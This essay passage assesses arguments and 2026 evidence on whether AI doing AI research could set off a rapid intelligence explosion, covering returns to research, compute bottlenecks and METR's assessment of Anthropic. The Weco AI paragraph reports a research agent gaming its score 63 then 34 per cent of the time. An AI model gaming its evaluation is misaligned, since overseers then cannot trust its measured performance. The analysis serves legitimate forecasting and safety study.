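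The quantum objection, which doesn't depend on speed, is that human-level intelligence may require quantum computing. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that there is no evidence that human thought relies on the relevant quantum effects, and that if it did, the explosion would only be delayed until quantum computers were available. AI systems now write essays and prove theorems on ordinary digital chips, so the objection looks weaker than it did in 2011.

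Loosemore and Goertzel say that an AGI seeking faster hardware would need a hardware laboratory and new experiments, some of which might be slow. The four answers that rely on hardware are therefore no stronger than their answer about slow experiments.

### Would experiments keep up?

Loosemore and Goertzel accept that greater intelligence can't speed up every process. Nine women can't produce a baby in one month, and a silicon crystal takes time to grow. But they argue that a more intelligent experimenter might get the same information from a tiny, quick experiment without waiting for the crystal.

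Their main argument is that science is unlikely to have reached two separate limits at the same time. Research is already limited by a shortage of good scientists, who are expensive and hard to find, so they find it implausible that the speed of experiments has also reached its limit. If the world had twice as many scientists, they argue, some would surely discover faster ways to experiment. They add that companies complain about the cost of research staff and "do not complain that nature is just too slow".

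In a 2013 review of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the blogger Peter McCluskey gives the best answer to this. Complaining about nature doesn't speed it up, so a lack of complaints proves little. More importantly, research managers divide their money between scientists and machines so that an extra dollar achieves about as much spent on either. It is therefore no coincidence if a well-run laboratory is short of scientists and experimental capacity at the same time.

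Suppose, for example, that a laboratory's output is the square root of the product of its number of scientists and its amount of equipment, and that a unit of each costs the same. The laboratory does best by spending half its budget on each. If it then got a thousand times as many scientists for free, with no more equipment, its output would rise about 32 times. If instead every discovery needed a fixed amount of time on the equipment, output wouldn't rise at all.

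So the coincidence argument refutes only the claim that experiments have reached an absolute physical limit. McCluskey accepts this and doesn't think slow experiments would prevent a thousandfold rise over a century, but does see them as an important obstacle to a rise within days or weeks.

Loosemore and Goertzel state a similar condition themselves. They say that a 1,000H AGI might produce the next thousand years of science in one year, and add in brackets that this assumes the speed of physical experiments doesn't become a significant factor. That assumption is very demanding, because waiting for experiments limits the speed-up just as waiting does in Muehlhauser and Salamon's formula. Even if such waiting takes up only a thousandth of research time today, a thousandfold increase in thinking speed would make research only 500 times as fast, half the speed-up they suggest.

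Loosemore and Goertzel imagine an AGI going from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Einstein took about nine years to get from starting university to special relativity, which would be a little over three days at a thousand times the speed. Relativity is also an unusually favourable example, because Einstein worked largely from results that others had already published. The most famous early test of general relativity had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919, which faster thinking could not have brought forward. Another commenter on LessWrong argues more generally that extra thinking time lets an AI read the literature sooner but doesn't supply new data.

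Loosemore and Goertzel's case is stronger for AI research, where many experiments consist of running programs. Faster chips would speed up both the AI researcher and the experiments. But if the AI gets more thinking done by running more copies of itself on existing chips, the copies compete with the experiments for computing time.

### The forecast about money

Loosemore and Goertzel were sure that growth rates and the investment climate would "quickly become irrelevant" once AGI was close. Software companies, banks and armies would want it. Governments would race to build it before their rivals, and might devote whole economies to it, as in the Apollo programme. Even Japan, whose economy was stagnant, would find the money. Investment in AGI was weak when they wrote, but they thought the shortage too unstable to be permanent, and expected a boom like the one that launched the internet in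 the late 1990s.

The investment boom came before anyone had built the machine that was supposed to trigger it. According to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by the venture-capital firm GV, one young company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion to build AI that improves its own code. That would have been an extraordinary sum for the whole field of AGI in 2011, and much larger companies are now pursuing the same goal.

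In their 2011 article, Loosemore and Goertzel also predicted that advances in neighbouring fields would keep reducing the investment needed to reach an AGI capable of starting an explosion. The chapter leaves this prediction out. Matching the abilities of an older AI system does become cheaper over time, but developers have spent more and more to build the most capable systems. A company that needs $650 million at an early stage fits the prediction poorly.

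Loosemore and Goertzel correctly expected money to become plentiful, but they were wrong to think it would stop mattering. AI developers still have to choose between researchers and chips, and investors can change their minds. Companies that borrow to build data centres also need revenue to repay their loans, whether or not AI is improving. The Apollo comparison offers limited reassurance, because Congress was already cutting NASA's budget before the first Moon landing.

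### Bishop's commentary

Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, leaves the technical details to others and looks for assumptions that could turn out differently. He mainly questions whether an AGI would understand its own design, as the argument requires. Humans don't understand their own brains, and an AGI might not understand itself either. If it were a neural network, Bishop says, it would be "literally impossible" to understand why it makes the judgements it does.

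Loosemore and Goertzel could reply that their machine needs to understand only what its builders understand. The people who improve neural networks know the layout of the network, the data and the training method, and they have made great progress without being able to explain what most of the individual connections do. An AGI with the same knowledge could do the same work, and could also study its own connections, which is hard but not impossible.

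Another reply is that self-understanding may not be necessary. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, with no understanding of brains. The Innermost Loop's newsletter issue *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) describes a recent example from the company Weco AI. One AI agent repeatedly rewrote a second agent that did research, and scored it with a measure the second agent couldn't see. After eight days and seven versions without human help, the research agent outperformed the version that people had spent two years adjusting by hand. Its rate of gaming the score also fell from 63 to 34 per cent.

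Seven versions are too few to tell whether the gains would continue, but they do show that an AI can improve another AI by measuring what works. The process needs a good measure, which is easier to find for a programming task than for general intelligence. It also takes many experiments, since an agent that doesn't know why a change helped has to try many that don't. If an AI doesn't need to understand itself, an explosion is therefore easier to start, but slow or expensive experiments become a more serious obstacle.

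Bishop also thinks Loosemore and Goertzel assume that a single machine would set off the explosion, when teams of AGIs seem more likely. This objection does little to weaken their argument, because they rely on communities of copied experts, as Bishop partly acknowledges. They also reject the "Bruce Wayne" scenario, their name for a lone inventor building the first AGI in secret. The number of machines matters more for Sandberg's original question of whether one superintelligence would dominate the rest.

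Bishop's last objection is that Loosemore and Goertzel never say how fast counts as explosive. If humans create an AGI, it will be the only known case of one intelligent species creating another intelligence, and it will have taken some 50,000 years. Bishop finds it "quite a stretch" to go from there to 100H in a short time. The comparison is poor, because humans spent nearly all of those years without science or computers, and an AGI would start with both. But Bishop is right to object to the missing definition, because a forecast that allows anything from months to a century is very hard to refute.

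### What Goertzel has said since

Goertzel has since become much more specific about the speed of an intelligence explosion. In an essay on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) agreed with Bostrom that the gap between human-level and radically superhuman AI would probably be years, not decades. He expected significantly fewer than the 16 years Kurzweil had predicted, from 2029 to 2045. He disagreed with Bostrom about the danger, arguing that Bostrom and others had shown that a disaster was possible but often wrote as if they had shown it to be likely.

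In 2024 Goertzel still tied the explosion to self-understanding. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* quotes Goertzel's view that once an AGI can "introspect its own mind" it can do science and engineering at a human level or above, and so build a smarter successor. Goertzel's *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) answered a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In its central point, as quoted in Clark's *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (2025), Goertzel accepts that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but calls the leap from there to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination".

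Goertzel gave the most detailed forecast in a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He predicted human-level AGI around 2029, give or take a few years, and a massive increase in capability 6 to 12 months later. By rewriting its own software, the AGI would become 10 to 100 times as efficient on the same hardware. Better chips, made by adapting existing factories, might add another factor of about 100 within another year or two.

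This reverses the order of the 2012 argument, in which faster hardware was the fallback in case software proved too hard to improve. The change makes the early part of the forecast more plausible, because new software doesn't have to be manufactured. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* similarly separates feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production, and warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do. Goertzel's evidence for the software gain is that present-day software is far from optimal. That is a good reason to expect some improvement, but it doesn't show how hard the last factor of ten would be to find. The second stage still depends on experiments with chips, and Goertzel offers no new argument that those would go quickly.

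Goertzel doesn't think the starting condition has been met. In the debate, he says large language models partly lack self-understanding, along with common sense, creativity and a grounding in reality. He expects them to be a useful component of an AGI but not its core, partly because developers freeze a model after training, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works.

Goertzel expects months rather than a week, and the only reason he gives is that a sensible AGI would be cautious about altering its own machinery, as a person would be about taking a soldering iron to their own brain. But he also worries about an American AI and a Chinese one each being forced to upgrade itself faster than the other, and a cautious AGI would fall behind in such a race.

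## Does AI that does AI research speed up its own progress?

Goertzel's forecast of 6 to 12 months, like the 2012 arguments, depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Neither Muehlhauser and Salamon nor Loosemore and Goertzel estimated this amount. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) made it the central question and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Thinking can produce faster chips or better algorithms, which make more thinking possible, much as a company reinvests its profits.

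Yudkowsky, who worked at the same institute as Muehlhauser and Salamon, wanted each side to write down the curve it believed in, so that it could be disproved with historical evidence. Possible evidence included the record of chess programs, but people drew opposite conclusions from the same cases, and Yudkowsky left many of the questions open.

### Returns to research

Later writers have reduced the software part of the problem to one number, the returns to research, r. This is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort, E, doubles, so efficiency grows in proportion to Eʳ. Software that is twice as efficient needs half the computing power for the same work, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

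Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. To double efficiency, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires E to grow by that factor again, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last one. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
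|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | about 18,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.5 years |

Each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before when r is 1.2, and 2.69 times as much when r is 0.7. Progress speeds up only if this factor is below 2, which requires r to be above 1.

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient, which is not the same as making it a thousand times as intelligent. Ten doublings may also not be possible, because r must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of what the chips can do.

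### What r might be

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a field's research effort has grown with how fast its software has improved. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden did this for Forethought in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They started from historical estimates for fields such as image recognition, then used their judgement to adjust for factors missing from the data. They estimated that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over AI research, with a central estimate of 1.2. They guessed there was a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

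Those are the top and bottom rows of the table, so the range covers almost every possible answer. An earlier study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) is also inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarize it as finding that r could be above 1, though the evidence is imperfect and varies by field.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with those who expect an explosion, because an extraordinary claim about growth needs extraordinary evidence. Thorstad also sees good reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, the slowest step limits any process, and physics limits hardware. Exponential growth in computing power, Thorstad adds, has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings.

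The best reply to the point that ideas get harder to find is that r already includes this effect. The standard example is the chip industry. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculated that keeping up Moore's law had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over those four decades, the number of researchers doubled about four times, and the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times. If cumulative effort grew about as fast as the number of researchers, r was roughly 5. So ideas can become much harder to find in a field where returns are still far above the threshold.

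The chip figure is weak evidence about AI software, though, and chipmakers also spent heavily on new factories. The argument from linear gains is weaker, because it depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means expected odds of ten to one, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially rising odds against a fixed opponent. Nobody knows which kind of scale fits research ability. Thorstad's point about the slowest step needs a separate answer, because AIs that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think.

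### Can more thinking replace computing power?

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas can for electricity in heating a house. They are complements if it can't. For example, a bus company with twice as many drivers but no more buses carries few extra passengers. If researchers and computing power are substitutes, millions of AI researchers could keep making progress by designing cleverer, smaller experiments. If they are complements, a shortage of chips would eventually hold back the AI researchers' progress.

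Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, and an explosion requires discoveries to become easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

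The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, these companies increased their computing power per employee so much that computing took a growing share of their budgets. Companies do this when computing can replace labor. The resulting estimate is σ = 2.58, which means the two are strong substitutes.

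The second version of the calculation counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest training run, instead of raw computing power. Computing got cheaper, but the largest runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as buyers do when something they can't replace gets more expensive. This version gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

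The two versions disagree because the same spending looks like a response to a falling price in one and a rising price in the other. We can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, a ratio of one to three, and they applied it to every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes a constant number of large experiments, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculate the price of computing differently.

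Even if σ is below 1, the limit set by computing power may not matter soon. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, suppose the two inputs start with equal weight and computing power stays fixed while the number of researchers grows without limit. Research effort can then grow at most 2-fold if σ is 0.5, 16-fold if σ is 0.8, and about 300-fold if σ is 0.89. Better use of small experiments would raise these limits further. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. An AI that was better than people at predicting large results from small ones would therefore ease the shortage of computing power.

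The case between substitutes and complements is σ = 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this case for technology in general. It gives cognitive work a weight of 70 per cent in research effort, because staff account for about 70 per cent of research spending. Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies research effort by only 1.62. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last, so it takes 1.10 times as long and progress slows. AI companies spend heavily on chips, so the weight of cognitive work is probably lower for them, which makes an explosion even harder.

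All these calculations start after AI has taken over the whole of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that. It divides research into many tasks that can't fully replace one another, and separates two effects of better AI: each chip produces more research, and fewer tasks can be done only by humans. Greater efficiency alone can't advance the process far, because even a million copies of an AI can't help with a task that none of them can do. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so its conditions are in addition to Whitfill and Wu's.

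### How well AI does research tasks

By late 2026 there was direct evidence to compare with the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

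The models did much worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choices about what to work on next are hard to check too, because it may take months to see whether a choice was good. This makes it harder to train models to choose well by trial and error.

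The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models and marked the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They still earned most of the marks, with GPT-6.2 Astra averaging 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaging 82. A few weeks earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had reported 65 per cent for the leading models, including Fable's previous version.

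Rapid progress on such tests doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is growing at a steady exponential rate, which companies could achieve by adding chips and staff at a steady rate. An explosion requires the doubling time to keep shrinking because of work done by AI. Even when progress speeds up, the cause may be something else. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. People could have invented reasoning models without help from AI.

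### Measurements inside the companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to testing the loop. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as the earlier trend, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

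METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's AI development. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. METR also said that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

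Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers would have to work for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the speed of overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

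If AI did cause most of the doubling, research labour and computing power for experiments seem unlikely to be strict complements at present. If they were, extra labour would have achieved nothing unless computing power had also grown faster. But the doubling doesn't show that r is above 1. A sudden tenfold increase in research labour would produce a burst of progress at any positive r. When r is low, the burst fades as ideas get harder to find, and one year is too short to tell a burst from a lasting acceleration.

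The agreement with the staff's own estimates is weak support, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa still infers that AI coding tools have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but some colleagues disagree.

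Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

The 88 per cent figure counts every code change that needed a human, whether an engineer wrote half of it or typed one sentence of instructions, so it doesn't show what share of the research people do. The other 12 per cent may be routine repairs, and no count of code changes includes the time people spend choosing experiments or interpreting results. The steady index is better evidence against a speed-up than this figure.

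In an interview reported by The News International in November, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark and the October finding could both be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. But the remark came without a measurement, so it gives little reason to doubt the finding.

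### How far informed people disagree

METR's assessment of Anthropic persuaded many people that an explosion could be close. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) collects other reactions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended a trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, but notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change in its rate.

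These extrapolations depend on the trend continuing in the parts of research that models do worst. Todd's date is also only the starting point for the calculation with r. A company could automate all its research in 2027 and then find that r is 0.7.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They also expect society to transform more slowly than AI improves, because people and organisations change slowly. This second argument is about what happens after AI becomes more capable, so it is not an objection to an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory. A company could build a superintelligence years before hospitals and courts worked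 out how to use it.

Erdil, whose 2024 study found mixed evidence about r, took part in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.
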